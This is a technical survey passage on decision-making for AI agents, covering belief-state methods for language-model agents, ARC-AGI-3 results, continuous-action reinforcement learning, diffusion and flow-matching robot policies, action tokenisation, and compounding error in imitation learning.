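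Pushing the numbers in the direction the probe had learned had little reliable effect. It worked better to use a direction based on how the numbers normally differ when one action is better than another. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in the maze from 14% to 30% on a test set, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in WebShop from 0.36 to 0.45. At least some of the information can therefore guide the agent's actions, but it normally doesn't do so enough. A more accurate record would do little to fix this failure, because the failure occurs after the agent has taken in what it saw.

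### Four ways to supply a belief

Several groups have tried to replace the growing record with something closer to a belief state.

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine is a separate program that runs the Bayes filter. At each step, it gives the language model the probability of every state, and the model chooses an action from these probabilities alone. The prompt omits the record, so two records that support the same belief produce the same prompt.

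Lidayan and colleagues' ABBEL system keeps the belief in ordinary prose and calls the model twice per step. The model first rewrites its belief using the latest observation, then chooses an action based only on the new belief.

In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) have the agent track its progress through the task instead of describing the hidden state. If the task is to warm some milk, the agent's notes might contain its current stage (finding the milk), the cupboards it has tried at this stage, and a few earlier observations it chose to save. Jiang and colleagues call these notes a belief state but point out that they aren't a probability estimate.

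A prose summary usually doesn't distinguish facts from guesses. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore has one model write a list of short claims about the world and attach one of seven labels to each, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". A second model uses this list and the latest observation to choose the action. *Agent-BRACE* trains the two models together.

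| Method | Main result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-State Engine | GPT-4o opens the right door in 38 of 40 tiger games, against 32 of 40 without the filter | A full list of states, with T and O |
| ABBEL | 40% more correct answers than MEM1, an earlier summarising agent, using 67% of the memory, on tasks with 16 questions | Reinforcement learning and, for the best results on some tasks, a way to grade each belief |
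| PABU | Completes 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, 23.9% better than earlier agents, in 9.5 steps instead of 13.0 | Records of successful runs, labelled with stages of progress |
| Agent-BRACE | Wins 72.8% of text games against 59.5% for the best rival with one small model, and 79.3% against 74.0% with another | Categories of belief chosen in advance, and another model to judge the claims during training |

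The evidence for the Belief-State Engine is more limited than its abstract suggests. The abstract mentions six rival methods, ten variations and a repeat with an open model. According to the paper, the budget covered only two of the rivals, three of the variations and no open model. The experiment compared GPT-4o using the filter with two rivals, GPT-4o given only the latest observation and GPT-4o given its own prose summary. None of these agents received the full record, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that giving an agent the record works worse than giving it a belief. On a larger task, breaking into a simulated network with 64 possible states, the agent with the prose summary had the highest average score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

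Lidayan and colleagues compared agents that relied on beliefs, meaning their own summaries of what had happened, with agents that had the full record. Without special training, agents usually did better with the full record. Relying on summaries lowered the success rate by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and up to 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some summaries contained faulty deductions, such as that a secret code had no repeated digits, and others described events that had never happened. An agent with the full record could notice and correct such a mistake, but an agent with only the summary kept relying on it until a new observation contradicted it.

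Training closed most of this gap. Lidayan and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for accurate beliefs as well as for completing the task. It made 7% fewer wrong guesses in a code-breaking game than the same model trained with the full record, but passed 7.7% fewer tests in a programming task. With 16 questions to look up, it did about as well as the full-record agent while using a thirteenth of the memory, even when it wasn't rewarded for accurate beliefs. So far, the main benefit is lower memory use rather than better decisions. None of these episodes lasted more than 20 steps, so they don't show how accurate beliefs remain over the hundreds of steps that a large software project might take.

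Agent-BRACE ran for up to 100 steps, although its training episodes lasted at most 15. Its stated confidence became more accurate as an episode went on, and the share of claims it marked as confirmed rose from 21% to 52%. But in a cooking game with Qwen3-4B, it succeeded less often (69.0%) than an agent trained to act directly, without writing down a belief (75.5%). Singh and colleagues also tested PABU on their games, where it succeeded only about 60% of the time, so its 81.0% in other environments may not carry over to new ones.

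All of these methods require someone to know in advance what to track, or to have examples that show it. The Belief-State Engine requires the most because it needs a supplied model, and Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that its guarantees fail if that model is wrong. ABBEL requires the least because its basic instructions are the same for every task.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test puts agents in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The agent sees a grid of coloured squares and has to find out what its controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. In POMDP terms, the rules and the goal are part of the hidden state.

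The foundation reports that people can solve every game. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so an agent that finds a solution by chance after thousands of random moves scores very low. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the agent solved 60% of the games.

The foundation has published these verified scores, the later ones in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

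| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, at release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Even by that figure, agents went from almost complete failure to roughly human efficiency on many of these games in six months. This is strong evidence that the best language-model agents can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what is hidden. Results from the small models that Ye and colleagues and Zou and colleagues trained no longer indicate what is possible. But an agent can't score at all in ARC-AGI-3 without exploring, whereas the planted solutions tested whether an agent notices useful information when it already has a plan. A high ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't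 show whether it would.

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that the last two scores belong to the same model on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for context management, which means choosing what text the model continues to see as the game goes on. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness.

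The most natural explanation is that, with the Standard harness, the model often lost or failed to use what it had already found out. If so, an agent can score low because it didn't keep what it learned, even if it was able to learn it. The 99.9% also supports the reply to Chattopadhayay and Halder, since the model did almost perfectly once it had a well-kept record, without being given a list of states or a Bayes filter.

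The two scores don't show which of OpenAI's features caused the difference, or whether all of them concern memory in the ordinary sense. The model may also have been trained to work with OpenAI's context management, in which case a neutral harness puts it at a disadvantage. Other companies' models might gain as much from harnesses designed for them, or much less. Each score measures a model and a harness together, so a business that uses the same model in a different harness can't assume it will perform as well.

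## Choosing an action from a continuum

The language-model agents in the previous section choose from finite lists of words, commands or keys. An agent controlling a robot arm has to choose a real number for every joint, many times a second. DeepMind's Atari agent could score every joystick action and take the one with the highest score, but an agent can't score every action on a continuum because there are infinitely many.

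The agent could instead search for the highest-scoring action at every step. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) say in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that this is too slow to be practical when a large neural network computes the score.

### The cost of a grid

A designer can turn the continuum into a list by allowing only a few settings for each joint. For an arm with seven joints, even the coarsest useful grid, with three settings per joint, has 2,187 possible actions. A grid with 11 settings per joint has 11^7, or about 19.5 million, and if each joint turns through 180 degrees, those settings are still 18 degrees apart. Settings 1.8 degrees apart give about 10^14 actions. Lillicrap and colleagues add that a grid throws away useful structure, because an agent that treats neighbouring settings as unrelated has to learn about each one from scratch.

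Scoring each joint's settings separately takes only 7 × 11 = 77 outputs, but the chosen settings may not work together. Suppose a robot with two grippers can carry a tray around either side of a pillar. If each gripper independently picks left or right with equal probability, they go opposite ways half the time and drop the tray.

*Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) restores coordination by choosing one dimension at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones:

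p(a₁, …, a₇ | s) = p(a₁ | s) × p(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × p(a₇ | s, a₁, …, a₆)

Once the first gripper has gone left, the second can go left with certainty. The network compares only 11 settings at a time, but it has to make seven choices in a row for each action, and the settings are no finer than before. Language models also produce text one token at a time, and robot models built on them choose actions this way too.

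### Adjusting an action instead of listing them all

A network can also output the action directly, usually with a Gaussian policy. The network gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each joint, and the agent draws the joint's movement from that bell curve. For seven joints, the network outputs 14 numbers, however fine the movements are.

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent learned by policy gradients, and the same method works for continuous actions:

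∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × Adv(s, a) ]

J is the expected total reward, ∇J is the direction to change the network's weights to increase J, and Adv(s, a) is how much better action a was than the policy's average in state s. For a Gaussian policy, the gradient of log π with respect to its mean μ is (a − μ)/σ². If the mean push is 5 newtons with a spread of 1, and a push of 5.8 newtons earns 2 more than expected, the update moves the mean up in proportion to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A push of 4.2 newtons that earned 2 less than expected would move the mean up by the same amount.

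This never requires a list of actions, but it learns slowly, since each attempt shows only whether one random variation helped. The deterministic policy gradient uses more information. It trains a critic, Q(s, a), to estimate the total future reward after any action, and uses the slope of that estimate to improve a policy μ(s) that always gives the same action in the same state:

∇J ≈ E[ ∇_a Q(s, a) at a = μ(s) × ∇μ(s) ]

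The first factor is which way to change the action slightly to raise its score, and the second is how to change the weights to move the action that way. If Q is 10 − (a − 3)² and the policy currently outputs 1, the slope is 4, so the action should increase. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) notes that the gradients of many random policies approach this product as the policies' spread shrinks to zero.

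Lillicrap and colleagues combined this gradient with deep networks in an algorithm called DDPG. It reuses stored experience and computes the critic's training targets from slowly changing copies of the two networks, because training was otherwise unstable. DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks with the same settings, and sometimes outscored a planner with full access to the simulator's physics. In a racing game, though, some training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap, while others with identical settings failed to produce a sensible one.

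Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, blame this brittleness on the interaction between the critic and a policy with no randomness. Their algorithm, SAC, rewards the agent for staying random:

J(π) = Σ_t E[ R(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(· | s_t)) ]

H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its actions are, and the temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. For a Gaussian, doubling σ adds about 0.69 to the entropy. The ideal policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9, the better one is 2.7 times as likely when α is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when α is 0.1.

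SAC then fits the closest policy its network can represent, usually a Gaussian. Its results were similar across training runs, and it learned to control a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, a task on which DDPG typically struggles. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so if the ideal policy has two separate peaks, a Gaussian policy can only center on one of them or spread across the gap between them.

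### What added noise can find

A policy with no randomness never tries anything new, so DDPG adds random noise to its actions during training. The noise helps the agent find small improvements near what it already does, but it is a poor way to find a different approach to the task.

If the spread is 0.1 and the useful action is 0.5 away, the agent will draw an action at least that far in the right direction less than once in three million steps. The problem gets worse with several joints. If a movement works only when each of seven joints moves at least one spread in a particular direction, independent noise produces it about once in 400,000 tries.

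Independent noise can also cancel out over time. Its average over 100 steps is typically a tenth of the size of the noise at a single step, so a heavy arm shakes in place. Lillicrap and colleagues therefore used noise that stays similar from one step to the next, which pushes the arm in one direction for long enough to move it. Even so, adding noise to the current policy's actions doesn't give the agent a reason to open a cupboard just to see what is inside.

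### Policies that use only the extremes

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues tested how much agents need a continuum of actions. They took four learning algorithms, including SAC, and replaced the Gaussian policy with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum value in each action dimension. On most of the simulated walking, running and balancing tasks, the restricted agents did about as well as the unrestricted ones. Many of the Gaussian agents had also learned to use mostly extreme actions.

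Control theory predicts extreme forces when there is no penalty for effort. If the effect of a push is proportional to its force, the value of a very short push plotted against force is a straight line, which is highest at one end unless it is flat. A penalty proportional to the square of the force turns the line into a curve that can peak in the middle, so a moderate force can be the best choice.

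The restricted agents did worse where moderate forces mattered. They could swing a pole upright on a cart and keep it there, but they kept incurring a penalty for effort because they couldn't make small pushes. When the researchers trained restricted agents to copy Gaussian ones, the copies did well on every task except the humanoid.

Extreme actions also helped agents explore. On tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for effort, the Gaussian agents learned to avoid effort and never found the reward. The restricted agents couldn't reduce their effort, and they did find it. This makes it hard to tell whether an agent scores well because its action space suits the task or because it explored more.

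A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can control forces precisely. A simulated body's inertia smooths out abrupt switches between full forward and full reverse, but on a real robot these switches waste energy and wear out the hardware.

### When the average of two good actions is bad

Trial and error takes many attempts, so designers often train robots by imitation learning, in which the robot learns a policy from an expert's recorded demonstrations. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to train a network to reproduce the expert's actions, often by minimising the squared difference between the network's action and the expert's.

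Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead. In half the demonstrations the expert steers left (−1), and in the other half right (+1). A network that always outputs +1 matches half the demonstrations and misses the others by 2, so its average squared error is 2. A network that always outputs 0 misses every demonstration by 1, so its average squared error is 1. Training therefore favours 0, and the agent drives into the obstacle. More demonstrations don't help, because the best prediction under squared error is always the average.

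A Gaussian policy has the same problem, since the best-fitting bell curve is centred on the obstacle. The problem also arises outside steering. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) gives the example of an arm that can put its hand in the same place with two quite different sets of joint angles. Averaging the two sets may put the hand somewhere else.

### Turning noise into an action

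Diffusion policies, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Policy*, borrow a method from image generators. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a recorded sequence of actions A⁰ and the observation O that came with it.
2. Choose a noise level k at random, and add random noise ε of that size to the actions.
3. Train the network ε_θ to predict the noise from O, k and the noisy actions, minimising the squared error.

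To act, the robot starts with pure noise A^K and removes a little at a time:

A^(k−1) = α (A^k − γ ε_θ(O, A^k, k) + fresh noise)

Here α and γ are settings for the size of each step, not the temperature and discount factor. After K steps, the sequence of actions resembles the demonstrations. Chi and colleagues used 100 noise levels in training but only 10 steps on the real robot, which together took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics processor.

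Flow matching does much the same thing with simpler mathematics. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give the version that many robot companies use. Training draws a random number z and a recorded action a, and places a point between them:

I_t = t a + (1 − t) z

The network b_t learns to predict the velocity a − z from the point I_t, the time t and the observation. To act, the robot draws a new z and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1, in perhaps ten small steps.

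This also minimises a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but only over the demonstrations that could have led to the current point. In the obstacle example, the velocity at t = 0 points towards the middle, because the noise is unrelated to which way the expert went. By t = 0.5, a point at 0.3 has a 77% chance of being on its way to +1, so the average velocity there is about 0.47 to the right. At −0.3, it is about 0.47 to the left. With a perfectly trained network, every positive starting number ends at +1 and every negative one at −1, so none of them ends at the obstacle.

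The robot also has to stick to its choice. If it sampled a new direction at every step, it might start left and then switch to the right. Chi and colleagues' policy uses action chunking, which means it generates a whole sequence of actions at once, so that they all follow the same route.

### How much the averaging problem matters

Diffusion Policy beat earlier methods by 46.9% on average across 15 tasks. The 2026 survey *World Model for Robot Learning* describes a wider move from direct prediction to diffusion and flow matching. Pan and colleagues found on 28 standard benchmarks that the usual explanation for these methods' success, that they can represent several good actions, was mostly wrong.

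One study compared direct prediction with flow matching using the same network designs for both, which earlier comparisons had not done. The two performed about equally on most tasks. Flow matching had a clear advantage only on a few tasks that need high precision, such as assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, where it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 58% for direct prediction.

The existence of several good actions can't explain that gap. When the researchers averaged 64 of the flow policy's possible actions and executed the average, success on the tool task fell only from 80% to 76%. If the policy had been choosing between two distinct routes, the average should have failed badly. When they retrained both kinds of policy on demonstrations with no randomness, flow matching still had the higher success rate, 72% to 64%.

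They attribute the advantage to correcting an action in stages, with noise added during training. A policy that predicts an action, refines it once and uses no randomness when acting did about as well as flow matching.

The averaging problem is rare in these benchmarks partly because two demonstrations seldom contain exactly the same observation. If the expert goes left when slightly left of centre and right when slightly right of it, the network can learn to switch sharply between the two actions. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* also found few conflicting actions in standard simulated datasets.

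Conflicts may be more common outside these benchmarks. Pan and colleagues leave open how often they arise when one model learns many tasks. Hidden state can also create conflicts, because an expert who remembers which cupboard is empty will act differently in front of two identical closed doors. A policy that can represent both actions still lacks the information to choose the right one.

### Turning movements into tokens

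A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Designers usually build one from a model already trained on text and images. That model produces tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the simplest approach is to turn movements into tokens too.

The most common scheme divides the range of each action dimension into 256 equal bins and uses one token per dimension per time step. For a joint that turns through 180 degrees, each bin is about 0.7 degrees wide. Rounding to the middle of a bin can therefore introduce an error of up to 0.35 degrees, which moves the end of a 70-centimetre arm by about 4 millimetres. That error is harmless when a robot is wiping a table but may be too large when it is inserting a plug.

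In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found that at 50 commands a second, each command is so similar to the last that a model can predict most tokens correctly just by copying. To isolate the effect, they trained a small model to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they divided the same curve into more time steps, from 25 to 800, the predictions got steadily worse, until the model only repeated its first value.

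Their remedy, also called FAST, compresses about a second of movement at a time:

1. Rescale each dimension so that nearly all its values lie between −1 and 1.
2. Describe each dimension's movement as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, using the same transform as JPEG images.
3. Multiply the size of each wave by 10 and round it to a whole number, so that most of the small, fast waves become zero.
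4. List the numbers with the slowest waves first, and replace common combinations with single tokens.

Only the rounding loses information. A larger multiplier preserves more detail but produces more tokens. With the standard settings, FAST was about as accurate as the bins and used far fewer tokens per second of movement:

| Robot data | Action dimensions | Commands per second | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
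|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 (simple tabletop tasks) | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID (varied tabletop tasks) | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

Models trained with bins made no progress at clearing tables or folding shirts, whereas models trained with FAST learned both.

Other tokenisers, such as *FASTer* (2025), compress movements with a trained neural network. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that this can be risky, because a learned tokeniser may have a tiny average error on the expert's movements and still turn two nearly identical movements into very different ones. They construct tasks where a robot using such a tokeniser performs badly however many demonstrations it has, even though the expert's behaviour is smooth and the system is stable. Equal bins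 can't fail this way because their error has a fixed limit everywhere.

Bins still have a cost that more data can't remove. For some tasks, Cao and Xie show, the expected loss of reward is at least proportional to

H (1/n + ε)

where H is the horizon, n is the number of demonstrations and ε is the largest rounding error. With unlimited demonstrations, the loss is still proportional to Hε.

### Training on tokens, acting with numbers

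Representing actions as tokens can make training faster. Pertsch and colleagues compared two versions of π0, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, one using FAST tokens and the other using flow matching. The FAST version performed about as well after a fifth of the computing time, and it followed instructions in everyday language more closely in one set of tests.

The FAST version was slower to act, though, taking about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 milliseconds for the flow-matching version. It had to produce 30 to 60 tokens one after another, each with the full language model of 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). The flow-matching version needed only 10 steps, using a separate module of 300 million parameters that *π0* (2024) calls the action expert.

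*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) combines the two. During training, the main model learns to predict action tokens, while the action expert learns to produce continuous movements from the main model's internal numbers. The training algorithm stops the action expert's errors from changing the main model, because the action expert starts out random and would otherwise disrupt what the main model has already learned. When the robot acts, it uses only the action expert's movements. The later model in *π∗0.6* (2025) is trained the same way, and its action expert has 860 million parameters and outputs joint angles and gripper commands 50 times per second.

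### Acting while the model computes

A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds, and large models can't compute that fast. In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), one run of the model took about 170 milliseconds, or about six control steps for the robot in that paper. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) concludes that real-time control is practically impossible if the robot waits for its model before each movement.

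Robots therefore compute the next sequence of actions while carrying out the current one. The system in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) uses its recent delays to estimate how long the next computation will take. By the time the new sequence is ready, the time for its first few actions has passed, and the robot has executed actions from the old sequence instead. If the two sequences don't match where they meet, the arm jerks.

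*Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) shows that models that produce tokens one at a time can keep up a steady stream of actions in the same way, but also that a steady stream doesn't mean the robot reacts quickly. With a delay of 267 milliseconds, as in the main experiments of *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, a cup sliding at half a metre per second would move 13 centimetres before the robot could respond. Even if the camera captures the whole scene, the robot is acting on an old image, so the current state is partly hidden from it.

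Pertsch and colleagues' slower model did no worse on the tasks they tested, but objects mostly stayed still in those tasks, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform when objects move quickly, as in catching a falling glass.

### Does tokenisation make the problem discrete?

Dividing each action dimension into bins gives the model a finite set of commands to choose from. A robot with 14 action dimensions and 256 bins for each has about 5 × 10^33 possible commands at every step, but the model can choose among them one token at a time, as it does with text. This lets designers reuse language models and their training methods.

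The task requires the same accuracy after the designer divides the continuous actions into bins. If a plug must be positioned to within half a millimetre and the bins are too wide, no sequence of tokens is accurate enough. The standard training method for language models also ignores how close a wrong answer was. If the right bin is number 128, it treats 129 and 255 as equally wrong, although 129 is a tiny error and 255 could throw the arm across the table. *ActionPiece* (2026) tries to correct this by training its tokeniser to keep physically similar movements close together.

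The time taken to choose an action also matters, because a robot's surroundings, unlike a Go board, change while the program is computing. More precise movements usually take more tokens and therefore longer to produce.

Feedback is the largest difference. A language model's chosen word appears in the text exactly as chosen, but when a robot commands a joint to turn 30 degrees, the joint may turn 29.6, and the object in its grip may slip by an amount that no token records. The robot has to detect and correct these errors. Cao and Xie's guarantees therefore depend on the physical system being stable, so that small differences in action fade instead of growing.

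## How small errors grow in continuous control

Both the policy and the machine affect whether a small error fades or grows. A robot that drifts a millimetre off course sees a slightly unfamiliar scene, and its response can reduce the drift or add to it. In imitation learning, the demonstrations contain few such scenes because the expert rarely drifts. Researchers call the resulting growth of small action errors compounding error.

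### Two kinds of error

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure a learned policy π̂ against the expert's policy π* in two ways:

- **Error on the expert's own states:** R_expert = Σ_t √E[ ‖π̂(x_t) − π*(x_t)‖² ]. The expert acts, and at each state x_t that it visits, the learned policy's action is compared with the expert's.
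- **Execution error:** R_cost = E_π̂[cost] − E_π*[cost]. The learned policy acts, and this is the extra cost it incurs over the whole task.

A designer can estimate the first from held-out demonstrations, but can only find out the second by running the robot.

The two can be very far apart. Suppose a policy's error moves a gripper 0.1 mm off course at each step, and any deviation from earlier steps is multiplied by λ:

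e(t+1) = λ e(t) + ε, with ε = 0.1 mm

| λ | Deviation after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 mm | 0.2 mm | 0.2 mm |
| 1.0 | 1 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.1 | 1.6 mm | 116 mm | 14 m |

With λ = 0.5 the deviation never exceeds 0.2 mm. With λ = 1.1 it reaches about 14 m in the calculation, although a real arm would hit something or reach the end of its range long before that. A policy ten times as accurate would reach the same deviation only about 24 steps later. Getting λ below 1 helps much more.

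### Stability

Control theorists call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this. For some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1, any two runs with states x and x′ and commands u and u′ must satisfy

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_{k≤t} C ρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖

In words, the effect of a difference in the starting states or in any command fades over time, though C allows it to grow somewhat at first.

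A system is open-loop stable if small errors shrink over time when the commands are fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable with a given policy if small errors shrink when that policy reacts to the state. A pole balanced on a cart is open-loop unstable because it falls over without corrections, but a good controller makes it closed-loop stable. Many robot arms are open-loop stable when they receive target positions, because fast built-in controllers keep pulling the arm towards the target.

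If the learned policy makes the system closed-loop stable, its execution error is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states. But a policy can imitate a stabilising expert very closely and still fail to stabilise the system.

### Why discrete actions are more forgiving

A program that imitates a chess expert can choose exactly the move the expert would have chosen, in which case it carries no error into the next position.

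Suppose an agent imitating an expert chooses a wrong move with probability at most p at each of H steps, measured on the states the expert visits. The chance of any mistake is then at most Hp. If each step can add at most 1 to the loss, a mistake adds at most H, so the expected loss is at most H²p. With 100 steps and one error per million moves, that is 0.01 out of a possible 100. A single mistake can still ruin an episode, but Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected loss grows at most quadratically with the number of steps. In 2024 Dylan Foster and colleagues showed that the loss function normally used to train language models can sometimes remove this dependence on the number of steps.

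These results hold only if the learner matches the expert exactly most of the time, which isn't feasible with real-valued actions. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action after n examples but almost never matches it exactly, so p in the formula above is 1 and the guarantee is worthless. Rounding actions into bins makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can compound.

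### The lower bounds

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues covers tasks that look easy. The system is stable both open-loop and with the expert in control, and both the system and the expert's policy are smooth and deterministic. The learner sees n demonstrations but doesn't know the system's dynamics (its transition function), and it can't practise or ask the expert anything.

The theorem applies to what the paper calls simple policies. A simple policy uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness is the same in every state. Simple policies include deterministic neural networks with smooth outputs and Gaussian policies with a fixed spread.

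For some families of such tasks, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to about ε_n, which shrinks as n grows. But whatever method produces the simple policy, its execution error on at least one task in the family is at least

C₂ min{ 1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²) }

Here C₂ is a constant, and L and M limit how steep and how sharply curved the policy can be. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε_n halves each time the number of demonstrations doubles, cancelling the growth over 100 steps takes about 130 times as many demonstrations.

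The result also covers methods other than behaviour cloning, including those that infer the expert's goals or learn from recorded rewards, as long as they don't interact with the system. A companion theorem shows that the large errors occur with at least a fixed probability, so rare disasters don't explain the high average error. The guarantee is weaker for a broader class of policies, whose randomness can vary with the state. Either their error grows exponentially, or extra demonstrations reduce it more slowly than they reduce the error on the expert's states.

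If the system may be open-loop unstable, the bound becomes C₂ min{ 2^H ε_n, 1 } for every method that learns from demonstrations alone, even if the policy remembers its whole history or changes abruptly from one state to the next. The bound grows about a thousandfold with every ten additional steps until it reaches its cap.

### Two machines with the same demonstrations

The proof for stable systems relies on two machines that the learner can't tell apart. Each has a state of two numbers, x and y, and takes two commands, u and v. With one choice of the proof's settings, they follow these rules:

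- **Machine 1:** next x = 1.25x + 0.375y + u, and next y = −0.375x + 0.5y + v
- **Machine 2:** next x = −0.9375x + 0.375y + u, and next y = 0.5y + v

Both machines come to rest if the commands are zero. On Machine 1, x would grow by 25% per step on its own, but a positive x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back.

In the demonstrations x starts at 0. On both machines, the expert sets u = −0.375y and v = 0, which keeps x at 0 while y halves at every step. The demonstrations are therefore identical on the two machines, and they never show what the expert does when x isn't 0. In that case the expert would add −1.25x to u on Machine 1 and 0.9375x on Machine 2. Each correction immediately returns x to 0 on the machine it is meant for.

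The learner has to choose some response of its own, ax. By copying the expert's u = −0.375y, it has also cancelled y's pull on x, so x now changes by a fixed factor at each step:

- on Machine 1, next x = (1.25 + a)x
- on Machine 2, next x = (a − 0.9375)x

The two factors always differ by 2.1875, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.16, makes any deviation grow by 9.4% per step on both machines, or about 7,800-fold in 100 steps. If the learner wrongly guesses that it has Machine 1, the deviation more than doubles at every step.

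Sending no commands would be safe on both machines, but it wouldn't match the demonstrations. A smooth policy also can't copy the expert when x is exactly 0 and act completely differently when x is slightly above 0. The first small deviation comes from another part of the state space, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version of Machine 1 with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. As behaviour cloning continued, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its execution error rose. Diffusion policies did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Random commands beat every learned policy. They caused larger deviations at first, but the machine's own stability kept these from growing. (The experiment scored only how far x strayed from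 0, not whether the machine did anything useful.)

### What the lower bounds leave open

The theorems prove only that some tasks are hard, and ordinary tasks may not be among them. The bound for unstable systems also requires a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

The argument also requires that the learner not know the dynamics. If it knew which machine it had, it could choose a value of a that works. More generally, a learner that knows the dynamics can limit itself to policies that keep the system stable, although finding one may take a lot of computation.

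Better demonstrations can also remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert stabilises the system, the error bound for plain behaviour cloning grows only linearly with the horizon. In the example, a few demonstrations that started with x away from 0 would show the learner the correct response.

Memory can also help with the stable machines. The machine's identity is a hidden part of the state that never changes, so a policy that remembers its last command and the result can work out which machine it has and respond correctly from then on. The lower bound for simple policies doesn't apply here, because this policy uses more than the current state.

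### Executing several actions without looking

Action chunking stops the policy from reacting badly to its own drift at every step. While the robot executes a chunk, its commands don't depend on how far it has drifted, so on an open-loop stable system the drift shrinks until the robot's next observation.

Suppose the drift shrinks by 20% per step on its own, but each reaction by the policy multiplies it by five. If the policy reacts at every step, the drift quadruples each time. With a chunk of seven actions, the drift grows by 5% from one observation to the next, and with a chunk of eight it shrinks by 16%. Even if each reaction multiplied the drift by ten, a chunk of 11 would be enough to shrink it.

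Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a general version of this. If the system is open-loop stable and the chunk length ℓ satisfies

ℓ > log(poly(L, C)) / log(1/ρ)

then the execution error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the task. Here poly(L, C) is a polynomial in the steepness of the policy and the stability constant. The policy must also be stable on some model of the system, though the model can be wrong. The robot has to execute the chunk, because predicting eight actions and using only the first gives no such protection.

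They tested this on the simulated tool-hanging task described earlier. The demonstrations came from a deterministic program with access to the full state, so neither hidden state nor human inconsistency could explain the results. The success rate rose sharply as the robot executed more of each chunk, then fell when the chunks became too long.

Stability is only part of the explanation, however. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier:

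| Policy | Libero-90 (90 simulated tasks) | Hanging a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation, one action at a time | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Random delay at each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

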